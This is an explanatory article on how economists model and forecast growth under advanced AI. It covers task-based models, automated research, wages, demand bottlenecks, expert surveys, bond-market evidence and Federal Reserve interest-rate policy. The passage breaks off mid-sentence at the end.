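Forecasters usually build scenarios with the same model they use for their baseline, and this is the hardest fault to fix. The model is fine for the IMF's AI surge scenario, which changes US output by half a percent, but much less suitable for an economy in which AI does most of the work.

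One reason is that the model keeps the old income shares. If capital grows by 10% a year and receives a third of national income, it adds 3.3 percentage points to growth. If machines replace so many workers that capital's share rises to 80%, the same capital growth adds 8 points.

A model can also project the wrong interest rates. Many central bank models treat high unemployment as a sign that output is below potential, so they would project rate cuts in a scenario with mass job losses. But if machines were already producing as much as they could, lower rates might only push up prices. The forecaster could correct this by separating unemployment from spare capacity in the model. To model growth far outside the historical range, the forecaster would also need to replace the production function.

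## Modelling growth outside the historical range

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). The low forecasts, such as Acemoglu's, add up savings on work that people already do. The high ones use growth models in which machines replace most workers, so companies can expand the workforce by building more machines. The results of these models depend largely on how much the tasks left to humans limit the gains from automating the rest, and on whether AI can speed up research.

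### Complements and substitutes

Most of these models divide production into tasks and combine them with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

output = (average of each task's output^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Tasks are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

Suppose an economy has two equally important tasks and AI raises the output of one of them 100-fold. If the elasticity of substitution between the tasks, σ, is 2, total output rises about 30-fold. If σ is 1, it rises tenfold, and if σ is 0.5, it does not quite double. At 0.5, even an infinite amount of the first task would only double total output.

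A machine can be a perfect substitute for a worker within a task even if the tasks are complements. Companies switch to the machine once it does the task more cheaply. AI might replace everyone who draws building plans, for example, without making bricklaying any faster.

Jones and Tonetti consider an extreme case in which AI becomes infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP. Their formula is

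new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where s is the share of GDP in the automated tasks. The formula holds the output of all other tasks constant, so it leaves the replaced workers idle. If those workers and their equipment moved to the remaining tasks and were equally productive there, the exponent would be 1/(1 − σ). The table compares the two cases.

| Elasticity σ | Gain in output if replaced workers stay idle | Gain if they move to other tasks |
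|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 125% |
| 0.75 | 238% | 406% |
| 1 or more | Unlimited | Unlimited |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3 and stress how small the gain is. But it is small in large part because the calculation leaves much of the workforce idle. Lawyers would need time to become good electricians, so the gain would probably start near the first column and move towards the second over some years.

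There is decent evidence that σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1. Computing power has grown enormously, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If tasks were substitutes (σ above 1), that share should have risen as computing got cheaper. The exact value of σ is much less certain, because most studies estimate the elasticity between capital and labour rather than between tasks.

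### The idea-production equation

Even with complementary tasks, growth could keep accelerating if AI makes research faster. Economists usually model research with an equation like this:

growth rate of ideas = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

R is research effort, A is the stock of ideas, and θ is a constant. If λ is below 1, researchers partly duplicate each other's work. If β is above zero, ideas get harder to find as the stock grows. Jones and Tonetti set λ to 1 and β to 3, based on Nicholas Bloom and colleagues' 2020 study of US research.

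For ideas to grow at a steady rate, the rise in research effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty:

λ × growth of research effort = β × growth of ideas

With these values, if the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, ideas grow by a third of a percent a year. As in CBO's growth model, a 1% increase in ideas eventually raises output per person by 1.5% when capital receives a third of income. Output per person then grows by 0.5% a year. Actual growth has been faster, largely because research effort has grown much faster than the population.

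Now suppose that AI does all the research and society spends a fixed share of output on it. Research effort then grows with output. An extra 1% of ideas raises output by 1.5%, which pays for 1.5% more research, which produces another 0.5% of ideas. Each round is half as large as the one before, so the process dies out. Call this ratio between rounds Φ (phi). If the population grows at rate n, long-run growth follows from two conditions:

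growth of output per person = Φ × growth of total output

growth of total output = growth of output per person + n

Combining them gives

growth of output per person = Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

With Φ at 0.5 and n at 1%, output per person grows by 1% a year. Automated research doubles the long-run rate, but growth doesn't explode. If the population is constant, growth eventually fades to zero, although output may be far higher by then.

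If Φ is above 1, each round is larger than the last and growth keeps accelerating even with a constant population. Automating production as well as research can push Φ above 1. As capital's share of income rises, each new idea leads to more investment and therefore more output. The next table keeps λ at 1, β at 3 and population growth at 1%.

| Capital's share of income | Extra output per person from 1% more ideas | Φ | Long-run growth of output per person |
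|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.5% | 0.50 | 1% a year |
| One half | 2.0% | 0.67 | 2% a year |
| 60% | 2.5% | 0.83 | 5% a year |
| Two thirds | 3.0% | 1.00 | Keeps accelerating |

If AI automates research, the effect on growth will depend on how fast ideas get harder to find and on how much of the rest of the economy still needs people, so a forecaster can't infer explosive growth from automated research alone.

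### Steady automation in Aghion, Jones and Jones

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed how automation can continue for a long time without speeding up growth. In their basic model, machines and workers never get better at any given task. Growth comes from machines taking over more tasks, at a speed the modeller sets. The other main inputs are σ and the saving rate.

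If machines take over the same fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, output per worker settles at a steady growth rate:

growth of output per worker = fraction of remaining tasks automated each year / (1 − σ)

If σ is 0.3 and automation proceeds at 1.7% a year, which is Jones and Tonetti's estimate for US business since 1950, growth is 2.4%, close to the actual rate. The steady growth that balanced-growth models assume is thus consistent with a great deal of automation, and a forecaster can't rule out a later acceleration just because automation has never caused one before.

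What happens next depends on the last few tasks. If automation stops short of them, growth slows and output remains limited by what people can do. If machines take over every task in production, output becomes proportional to capital:

growth = share of output invested × (output / capital) − depreciation

Full automation of production alone need not make growth explosive. With a capital stock worth 2.5 years of output and 5% annual depreciation, investing 20% of output gives growth of only 3% a year, while investing 40% gives 11%. But if machines also do all the research, output per unit of capital keeps rising and growth accelerates without limit, even if ideas are getting harder to find.

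Physical steps can hold research back even when AI does other parts of the work. *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, published in The Gradient, gives an example in which AI reads the papers but a person still has to pipette fluids into test tubes.

### Wages in Korinek and Suh's scenarios

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh focus on the transition, especially its effect on wages. They rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines can handle increasingly complex ones as computing improves. The key inputs are how many very complex tasks there are, how quickly machines progress to more complex tasks, and how quickly the economy builds capital.

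"Scenarios for the Transition to AGI" (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how automation could affect output and wages. In its business-as-usual scenario, some tasks always remain too complex for machines, and automation is slow enough for wages to keep rising. In its other two main scenarios, machines can do everything people can after about 20 years or after about five. In both, output growth rises well above its historical range, but wages eventually collapse. Wages may start falling before machines can do every task if automation outpaces investment.

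To see why, suppose that σ is 0.5, there is one unit of labour, and a unit of capital does as much as a unit of labour on any automated task. The table gives output and the wage for a small and a large capital stock.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output, 10 units of capital | Wage, 10 units of capital | Output, 100 units of capital | Wage, 100 units of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
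| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 10.5 | 10.0 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 55.2 | 30.5 |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 101.0 | 1.0 |

Wages rise at first because abundant machine work makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. If capital is scarce, wages then fall as workers crowd into the few tasks left. More capital delays the fall and makes wages much higher in the meantime. But once machines can do every task, wages only match the return on a machine doing the same work, however rich the economy is.

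Strong wage growth would be hard for forecasters to interpret, because it would be consistent both with business as usual and with a collapse a few years away.

### From computing power to output in GATE

Korinek and Suh assume a path for automation. In March 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, released a model that uses spending on computing to calculate this path. The model's technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes a loop with three stages.

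1. Investment pays for chips and for research that improves chips and software. The result is "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better software.
2. Developers use part of the effective compute to train AI. Larger training runs produce AI that can do more tasks.
3. The rest runs "digital workers", who produce output together with people and ordinary capital. Some of the output pays for more AI investment.

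A hypothetical planner chooses how much to invest to maximise people's long-run welfare. Total factor productivity outside AI stays constant, so nearly all the extra growth comes from more workers (most of them digital) and more capital. The default σ is about 0.6.

The model's default settings assume that the largest training run at the start of 2025 used 5 × 10^25 operations, and that AI can do every task after a run equivalent to 10^36.5 operations. Larger runs automate no additional tasks until a little less than halfway between those two figures, measured in powers of ten. After that, each tenfold increase automates roughly another 15% of tasks.

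Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that world growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and 30% a year when it can do about 50 to 70%. In a more cautious version of their model, developers capture only part of the benefits of their research, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and workers can't change tasks. Growth in that version is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks.

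Much of this growth comes from the speed of automation. With GATE's default elasticity, if digital workers did 30% of tasks in unlimited quantities and people moved to the other 70%, output would rise by about 80% before companies added any ordinary capital. That gain is 22% a year if spread over three years and 6% a year if spread over ten. With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity (σ) of 0.3, the total gain would be about 39%.

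Forecasters can already check GATE's result for AI investment in 2025, and it is far too high. In the default run, the world invests $25 trillion in AI that year, about a quarter of its output. The five largest technology companies were set to spend a little over $1 trillion in 2025 and 2026 combined, according to BIS's *Artificial intelligence, growth and financial stability* (2026). Allowing for investors' doubts and for benefits they don't capture lowers GATE's first-year figure only to about 15% of world output.

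Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain the gap. They suggest that the world may be investing too little, but also that investors may see problems the model leaves out. The second explanation seems more likely to account for most of the gap, because GATE's default settings assume that investment is planned with certainty that AI will eventually do every task, and that physical work requires no robots. Potlogea and Ho consider the model's default growth of 23% in 2027 extremely unlikely.

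In its announcement of the *GATE* model (2025), Epoch AI recommends using it to understand how automation might unfold, not for precise numbers. The model's near-term path is clearly too fast, but its assumption of constant total factor productivity makes growth too low if AI speeds up research in other fields.

### The slowest-improving tasks

Jones and Tonetti start from history instead of computing power. Their model combines complementary tasks with the idea-production equation, and better ideas improve machines faster than people. They set σ at 0.3 and assume that people get 0.5% better at each task every year. In their first scenario, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as in US business since 1950. In the second, the gap across the whole economy is 9.5 points, matching the computer industry.

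At the first speed, annual growth rises from 2.0% now to only 2.5% in 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. Φ is about 0.95, which implies eventual growth of 19% a year, but the economy takes well over a century to get near that rate. The eventual rate is very sensitive to Φ, and a value of 0.90 would give 9%.

With the second speed, Φ is about 2. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some tasks always require people. No real economy can have infinite income, so the date only marks where the model stops being usable. The starting rate is well above recent US growth, which suggests that machines across the economy are not yet improving as fast as computers did.

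Jones and Tonetti also vary whether people remain necessary for a few tasks forever. If they do, growth is eventually about 0.5% a year, and if they don't, it becomes explosive. But at the first speed, the two paths look the same for 75 years, so forecasters with a ten-year horizon don't need to settle which assumption is right.

To calibrate their model, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge when companies had automated them. The answers imply that the automated share of tasks in US business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. If the true pace was half as fast, their estimate of machines' advantage would fall from at least 3.6 points a year to at least 0.1. By their approximate formula, Φ would drop to about 0.6 and long-run growth to little more than 1% a year.

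Models could also underestimate growth. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor argues that automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow for, and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. The post quotes 13% for that year from the fastest scenario in Jones and Tonetti's paper, but the figure in the March 2026 draft is just under 10%, so the numbers may still be changing.

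GATE differs from Jones and Tonetti mainly on whether the past speed of automation is a good guide to its future speed. Weak links slow growth in both models, but in GATE more computing power removes them within a couple of decades. Companies' slow adoption of AI so far supports Jones and Tonetti's view for the next several years. It is weaker evidence about a period in which AI could take over whole jobs without a company having to reorganise around its human staff.

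### A shrinking consumer market

Growth models usually assume that someone will buy whatever the economy can produce. *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), an October BIS working paper, drops that assumption. The BIS explains the mechanism in a box in its *Annual Economic Report 2026*.

In the model, worker households spend most of what they earn, while households that own capital save and invest more. As AI takes over tasks, income moves from workers to owners, so investment takes a larger share of output and consumer spending a smaller one. Companies will pay for the next innovation only if they expect future sales to cover its cost. When the consumer market becomes too small, they stop paying for innovation, and automation stalls even though more of it is technically possible.

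Suppose that automating a task costs a company $8 million and brings in sales of $10 million a year for five years, with a profit margin of 20% before that cost. Ignoring interest, the company earns $10 million over the five years, so it goes ahead. If sales are 30% lower, it doesn't automate the task, because the $7 million it would earn is less than the cost.

The report describes four paths.

| Scenario | Output growth | Labour's share of income | Neutral interest rate |
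|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Stays at about 2% a year | Roughly stable | Unchanged |
| Limited productivity boost | Permanently higher by a fixed amount | Falls less than in the demand bottleneck | Higher |
| Transformative AI | Keeps accelerating | Falls towards zero | Higher |
| Demand bottleneck | Rises, then falls below 2% | Falls, but less than with transformative AI | Rises, then falls below its starting level |

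The BIS economists set profit margins, product turnover and how long innovators keep their profits at standard values from earlier research. They generate the scenarios by changing how many tasks AI can automate and how strongly innovation depends on consumer demand. The bottleneck comes mostly from the strength of this dependence on demand, which nobody has measured for AI.

A fall in consumer spending as a share of output isn't enough to cause a bottleneck. If output doubles while consumption drops from 70% to 45% of it, the consumer market still grows by almost 30%. For a bottleneck to occur, the cost of the next innovation has to rise faster than that. Companies also sell to each other, and much of the AI industry's revenue currently comes from businesses. The bottleneck is therefore a plausible reason for growth to disappoint, but a weaker reason to expect growth below 2%.

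Alex Imas reaches a similar view in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* After working through several models, Imas concludes that a fall in output would require extreme assumptions, but weaker growth would not. Governments could also support demand by taxing owners and giving money to households.

*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) studies a shorter-run version in which workers' lost income causes a slump. The central bank can turn the slump into a boom by cutting interest rates, although AI also makes it harder to combine low inflation with high employment. Rate cuts would do less to offset the BIS mechanism if companies expected the consumer market to stay small permanently.

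### Measurements and guesses

These models look precise, but the evidence for their inputs varies greatly.

| Input | Values in use | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI investment, chip prices and size of training runs | Updated every year | Company accounts and technical data |
| Elasticity between tasks (σ) | 0.3 in Jones and Tonetti, about 0.6 in GATE | Studies of capital and labour, a rough guide to tasks |
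| Extra ideas from 1% more research (λ/β) | One third for the whole economy, 5.2 for chips | Past human research |
| Share of tasks automated so far | 81% of tasks in US business | ChatGPT's judgement |
| Computing power needed to automate everything | 10^33 to 10^41 operations | Mostly comparisons with the brain and evolution |
| Share of tasks that will always need people | Minus 3% to 3% in Jones and Tonetti | Chosen to show the possibilities |
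| Dependence of innovation on consumer demand | Varied between BIS scenarios | Assumption |

(In Jones and Tonetti's model, a negative share means that machines take over every task by some date.)

The first figure for research refers to ideas that raise productivity generally, while the second refers to computing per dollar. Research has improved chips greatly, but GATE also includes a physical limit on how efficient they can become.

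The computing requirement matters most for timing. Epoch AI takes the central value from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra and describes it as highly uncertain. If computing power grows 100,000-fold per decade, the trend Epoch AI uses to set its defaults, it takes 16 years to grow from the low end of the range to the high end.

Forecasters can narrow some of these ranges. Records of which tasks companies hand over completely to AI would be better evidence than a chatbot's answers about 1957. Tracking how companies' total spending on a task changes when AI makes it cheaper would help to measure σ directly. If spending falls, the task is a complement to the others. A laboratory could also compare how fast projects advance with and without AI researchers, though measuring how quickly ideas get harder to find would take longer.

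One option is to run a model many times with different inputs. In a RAND analysis, AI that can fully replace workers adds an average of 3.8 percentage points to annual GDP growth compared with AI that only assists them. The median difference is 2.6 points, so a minority of runs with very fast growth raises the average. RAND treats the result as an upper bound because the analysis assumes that developers make such AI safe and deploy it successfully.

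Some uncertainty would remain even with better inputs. The economist Matt Clancy, quoted in AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely, explosive growth is science fiction*, notes that 20% annual growth for a decade would compress about 90 years of progress into ten. He doubts that growth models can extrapolate that far, because simplifications that are harmless near 2% growth might be decisive at 20%.

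### Connecting a task model to a standard forecast

A forecaster can use a task model to produce the paths that a standard forecasting model takes as given. The most convenient starting point is the model by Korinek and colleagues, which gives yearly paths to 2030 for GDP, wages, labour's share of income and unemployment. In this model, displaced workers search for jobs in other occupations. In the mildest of its three scenarios, AI makes GDP grow up to half a percentage point faster by 2030, and unemployment is about 0.1 percentage points higher. GATE covers a longer period but does not include wages, prices or interest rates.

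The forecaster should start with investment, because it is observable. For the first few years, company spending plans are a better guide to investment than GATE's planner. The forecaster can enter that spending in the task model to estimate how much automation it produces, then enter the same spending in the standard model, subtracting imported chips from its effect on GDP. If the standard model also raises investment when productivity rises, the forecaster has to adjust that model's investment equation to avoid counting the same data centres twice.

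TFP takes more care because the two models define it differently. National accounts treat a digital worker's chips as capital. Suppose that the task model shows output growing by 8% a year and capital by 10%, with no change in hours worked. If capital receives 40% of income, TFP growth is

8 − 0.4 × 10 = 4%

If automation has raised capital's share to 60%, TFP growth is only 2%. A forecaster who combined 4% TFP growth with the 60% share would get output growth of 10% instead of 8%. The TFP path and the income shares therefore have to come from the same run of the task model.

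Real wages follow from output per hour and labour's share:

growth in hourly pay ≈ growth in output per hour + growth in labour's share

If output per hour grows by 8% and labour's share of income falls by 5%, from 60% to 57%, hourly pay rises by a little under 3%. The path of pay determines much of household spending and income tax revenue. The standard model can calculate both, along with inflation and the interest rates that companies would pay to finance new data centres.

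The forecaster should then put those interest rates and the level of consumer spending back into the task model and repeat the process until the two models agree. If higher rates make some data centres unprofitable, automation slows and the TFP path falls. If consumer spending lags far behind output, the forecaster can test how far companies would cut planned investment. This includes the BIS mechanism without assuming in advance that it will stop growth.

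## Attaching probabilities and using them in policy

A task model can produce a path for growth of 10% a year, but a central bank or finance ministry can't do much with it without some idea of how likely it is. In November 2026 Kevin Warsh, the chair of the Federal Reserve, said that Fed staff had begun to build AI scenarios. *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Warsh discussed a lasting boom, a slowdown after disappointing returns, and widespread job losses. He called the staff's work "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts".

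Since past data contain no growth that fast, forecasters have to get its probability from surveys, from market prices or from their own judgement.

### What economists expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute and academic economists, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI professionals, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Respondents first gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and matches their current cost and reliability. On average, economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance, moderate progress 47% and slow progress 39%.

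Respondents then forecast US growth, both overall and assuming rapid progress. The table shows each group's median forecast, in percent a year.

| Group | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029 if progress is rapid | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049 if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| AI professionals | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Public | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

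Karger and colleagues compared the economists' 2.5% forecast with nine official and private forecasts, eight of which were lower, at 1.9% to 2.1%. But even rapid progress adds only about a percentage point to the economists' forecast. The reason they gave most often was that earlier technologies took decades to spread.

If AI progress is rapid, the median economist in the survey sees a 10% chance that growth in the late 2040s will exceed 7%. Multiplying this by the 14% chance of rapid progress gives a rough probability of 1.4% for such growth. The full probability should be somewhat higher, because AI could also reach the level of the rapid scenario after 2030.

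The answer depends heavily on how researchers combine the responses. If nine economists see no chance of explosive growth and a tenth sees a 50% chance, the median is zero and the average is 5%. In the survey, the median responses imply a 10% chance that growth will exceed 7.0% in the late 2040s, given rapid progress. When Karger and colleagues pool everyone's probabilities, that threshold rises to 8.4%. Medians protect against careless answers, but they discard the views of the few respondents who take extreme growth seriously.

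Only about 3% of the invited experts completed the survey, and only two of the economists were from the group of well-known names. Reweighting the sample to match the invited economists made little difference to the results. A bigger weakness is that nobody has a track record on this question. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly in geopolitical tournaments. The survey's prizes rewarded good explanations because nobody can score 2049 forecasts for another two decades.

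Some of the answers may already be out of date. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. METR, which tests AI systems, reported in November 2026 that public models could complete half of its tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. METR's tasks are tidier than most freelance jobs, but AI seems to have reached the software part of the slow scenario about four years early. A 39% chance of slow progress now looks too high, although robots may still be behind.

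Correcting for this would settle only part of the disagreement about long-run growth. Karger and colleagues found that experts' views on growth differ mainly because they disagree about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they disagree about how soon it will arrive.

### What bond prices imply

Investors lose money when they are wrong, so their expectations might be better than a survey's. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates should reveal whether investors expect transformative AI. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect AI to kill everyone. In either case lenders are scarcer and real rates rise. A simple version of the relationship is:

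real interest rate = impatience + annual risk of extinction + γ × expected growth of consumption

Here γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 2, a common assumption, and investors become certain that consumption will grow 8 percentage points a year faster, real interest rates should rise by 16 percentage points.

Share prices are harder to interpret, because faster growth raises future profits but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today, so Chow and colleagues focus on bonds. Using inflation-linked bonds, and surveys of inflation expectations in 89 countries, they found that higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real rates. In an earlier blog post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets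 were badly underestimating it.

Low rates are much weaker evidence against a small chance of a boom. Suppose investors see a 5% chance that consumption will grow 8 percentage points faster from now on. People in that future would be so rich that a bond's payment would be worth very little to them, but because the chance is only 5%, this can lower the bond's price today by at most 5%. That would raise a 30-year yield by less than 0.2 percentage points and a 10-year yield by about 0.4 points. Real yields often move that much for other reasons, so a forecaster could not infer a 5% probability from them.

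Even the direction of the effect is in dispute. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026, updated from a 2025 paper) examines US bond yields around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading AI companies released major models. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, expected general AI sooner. Under the simple theory, good news about AI should have raised yields.

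Taken literally, the theory implies that an average release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 points a year or the annual chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Andrews and Farboodi consider the model's assumptions restrictive and discuss other explanations. One is that AI enriches people who own shares, while the people who set the price of safe bonds expect to gain less or even lose. In a model of this kind by Caleb Maresca of New York University, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026). But in Maresca's earlier *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), people save to secure a larger share of future AI labour, and interest rates rise well before any breakthrough.

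The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a post with the finance economists Howard Kung and James Paron, addresses the same puzzle by proposing that AI improves the government's expected finances, which makes its bonds safer. The asset manager PIMCO also mentions this effect, along with precautionary saving, in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*. Precautionary saving has less support, since Andrews and Farboodi find that changes in uncertainty about consumption appear to play little role. A follow-up study by Björkegren, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), finds that yields rose around releases of models that anyone can download, which further complicates the puzzle.

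Investors evidently react to AI news, but forecasters can't infer the probability of faster growth from yields without knowing whether optimism raises or lowers yields.

### Setting the odds by judgement

A forecaster can instead add a new regime to a regime-switching model and choose the probability of entering it. Suppose growth is 1.8% a year, and each year there is a 1% chance that it jumps to 10% and stays there. The chance of a jump within ten years is about 10%, and output at the end of the decade, averaged across the possible outcomes, is the same as if growth had been a steady 2.4%. If the annual chance is 2%, the equivalent steady rate is 2.8%.

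No data can show whether the probability of a jump in growth is 1% or 2%. The United States has gone 150 years without such a jump, but for nearly all of that time no AI existed that could have caused one.

A forecaster using a model like this has to be explicit about timing. If the 10% chance applied only to the first year, the equivalent growth rate would be 2.9% instead of 2.4%, because a boom that starts in year eight has little time to raise output by year ten.

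Splitting the probability into parts also helps. A forecaster might see a 30% chance of AI that can do most work, a 40% chance that companies then adopt it widely, and a 40% chance that wide adoption produces 10% growth. Multiplying these gives a 4.8% chance that all three happen. Lowering each part by 10 percentage points gives 1.8%, and raising each by 10 points gives 10%. Reasonable people could easily disagree by that much about each part, so their overall estimates could differ by a factor of five.

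### How much the smallest probability matters

Suppose a forecaster settles on an 80% chance that growth over the next decade averages 1.8%, a 15% chance of 3%, and a 5% chance of 10%. The most likely rate is 1.8%, and so is the median. To find average output, the forecaster has to compound each rate before averaging:

0.80 × 1.018^10 + 0.15 × 1.03^10 + 0.05 × 1.10^10 = 1.29

Average output is 29% higher after ten years, equivalent to steady growth of about 2.6% a year. The case with a 5% chance accounts for three quarters of the gain over the 1.8% path.

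The next table keeps the 15% chance of 3% growth and shifts probability between the other two cases.

| Chance of 10% growth | Chance of 1.8% growth | Average output after ten years (today = 100) | Equivalent steady growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85% | 122 | 2.0% |
| 2% | 83% | 125 | 2.2% |
| 5% | 80% | 129 | 2.6% |
| 10% | 75% | 136 | 3.1% |
| 20% | 65% | 150 | 4.1% |

The most likely rate and the median are both 1.8% in every row, so two forecasters could publish the same baseline even if their averages differ by 2 percentage points a year.

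The size of the boom matters even more than its probability. If the extreme case is 30% growth, a 5% chance of it raises the equivalent rate to 6.3%, and even a 1% chance raises it to 3.0%. A longer horizon also raises the equivalent rate, to 3.2% over thirty years with the original probabilities, because the gap between the fastest path and the others keeps widening.

None of the three cases has growth of 2.6%, so the average is a poor description of what will happen. The average is useful for valuing something that pays out in proportion to output, such as a share of future tax revenue. For most decisions, policymakers need the separate probabilities and an estimate of how much damage a mistake would do in each case.

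### Warsh's case for lower interest rates

Warsh has called AI the most productivity-enhancing wave of his lifetime. Cingari reports in *How AI is forcing central banks to rethink inflation and rates* that Warsh compared it to the late 1990s, when Alan Greenspan kept rates lower than standard rules suggested. If AI lets companies produce more with the same workers, the economy can grow faster without pushing up inflation. The Fed could then lower interest rates, as Rugaber (2026) explains in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*.

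The argument depends on the output gap. If AI has raised potential output by 2% without the Fed noticing, the economy has 2% more room than the Fed thinks, and the Taylor rule would recommend a rate 1 percentage point lower. In November, Warsh also said that AI might speed up the generation of new ideas and keep growth well above its long-run average, which would raise the growth rate of output as well as its level.

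Warsh has been more cautious about current policy. In his speech *In Our Time* (2026), given at the Fed's August gathering in Jackson Hole, he said that the potential for substantially higher growth was rising, but that policymakers can only infer what is happening to supply. Inflation was 3.7%, against a target of 2%, and he said the Fed's main focus should be on prices. The Fed tightened policy in September. By November, many of his colleagues were signalling support for further rate increases, according to Rugaber.

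Warsh also accepts much of the usual objection. EconoTimes' *Fed Chair Warsh Says AI Could Boost US Economic Productivity* (2026) reports his view that AI investment is raising demand now and will raise supply later. The disagreement is mostly about how long the increase in supply will take. In *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*, Levin (2026) calls lower inflation from AI a long-run bet and argues that AI is clearly adding to inflation now.

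### Demand may rise before supply

Companies have to build data centres before they can use them, which raises demand for workers, land, electricity and the savings that finance construction. More demand for savings raises the neutral interest rate, so if the Fed left its policy rate unchanged, it would be stimulating the economy more than before.

According to Cingari, Ben May and Daniel Harenberg of Oxford Economics argued in February 2026 that cutting rates in anticipation of AI's benefits would be a mistake. They pointed to data-centre investment, electricity prices and extra spending by people whose shares have risen. Goldman Sachs estimated that higher electricity costs would add 0.2 percentage points to US inflation in 2026 and 0.15 points in 2027. Both are small compared with the 1.7 points by which inflation exceeded the target in August, so electricity alone is a weak argument for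 higher rates.

Total investment has also risen less than spending on data centres suggests. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026), the five largest investors in data centres spent $200 billion in 2024 and may spend close to $1 trillion in 2027, compared with total private investment of about $5.5 trillion. But private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018 because housing investment has fallen. Cristina Arellano, an economist at the bank, adds that technology makes up about 15% of US output but only 7% of consumption, and that in standard models the neutral rate rises with consumption growth.

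AI is pushing the neutral rate up, but weak housing investment has largely offset this so far. Cutting interest rates would probably revive housing and remove the offset, so early cuts are riskier than they appear from the flat investment share.

The size of the inflation problem is a stronger argument against lower rates. Under the Taylor rule, inflation of 3.7% instead of 2% raises the recommended interest rate by about 2.5 percentage points. Hidden productivity gains would cancel that out only if output were about 5% below its true potential. CBO expects AI to raise output by only 1% over ten years, and usage data imply that AI had raised productivity by less than 0.4% by mid-2026. Warsh himself described the labour market as consistent with full employment.

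Even if Warsh is right about productivity, the long-run case for low rates is weak. With γ at 2, a lasting rise of half a percentage point in consumption growth raises the neutral rate by a full point. Faster productivity growth allows lower rates while supply is running ahead of demand. Once households and companies expect the growth to continue, they spend more, and rates can no longer be kept lower on those grounds. The bond studies don't rule out that AI will lower the neutral rate instead, but their explanations are too uncertain to justify a cut now.

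### What each mistake would cost

Suppose the Fed raises its estimate of potential growth by 1 percentage point for three years, and the boom never comes. Its estimate of potential output is then 3% too high, and if it follows the Taylor rule, it sets the interest rate 1.5 points too low. By the logic of Orphanides's calculation for the 1970s, inflation would eventually settle 3 points too high if the Fed never corrected the error.

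If the boom is real and the Fed ignores it, the errors are the same size but in the opposite direction. Rates are 1.5 points too high, inflation drifts down, and up to 3% of what the economy could produce goes unused. The Washington Examiner's *Kevin Warsh just challenged the Fed's artificial speed limit on US growth* adds that tight policy would discourage the investment that creates new capacity. This is a fair point, although AI companies have kept investing heavily while rates were rising.

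At present, acting on a boom that proves false would do more harm than missing a real one. By August, inflation had been above target for 65 months, and another rise could convince people that it will stay high. If the Fed missed a real boom, inflation would fall towards the target, and the Fed could respond by cutting rates. Greenspan had more freedom in 1996 because inflation was low. If inflation were at or below 2%, avoiding a missed boom would matter more than it does now.

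A policymaker can put this as a threshold. Acting on a break is worthwhile if

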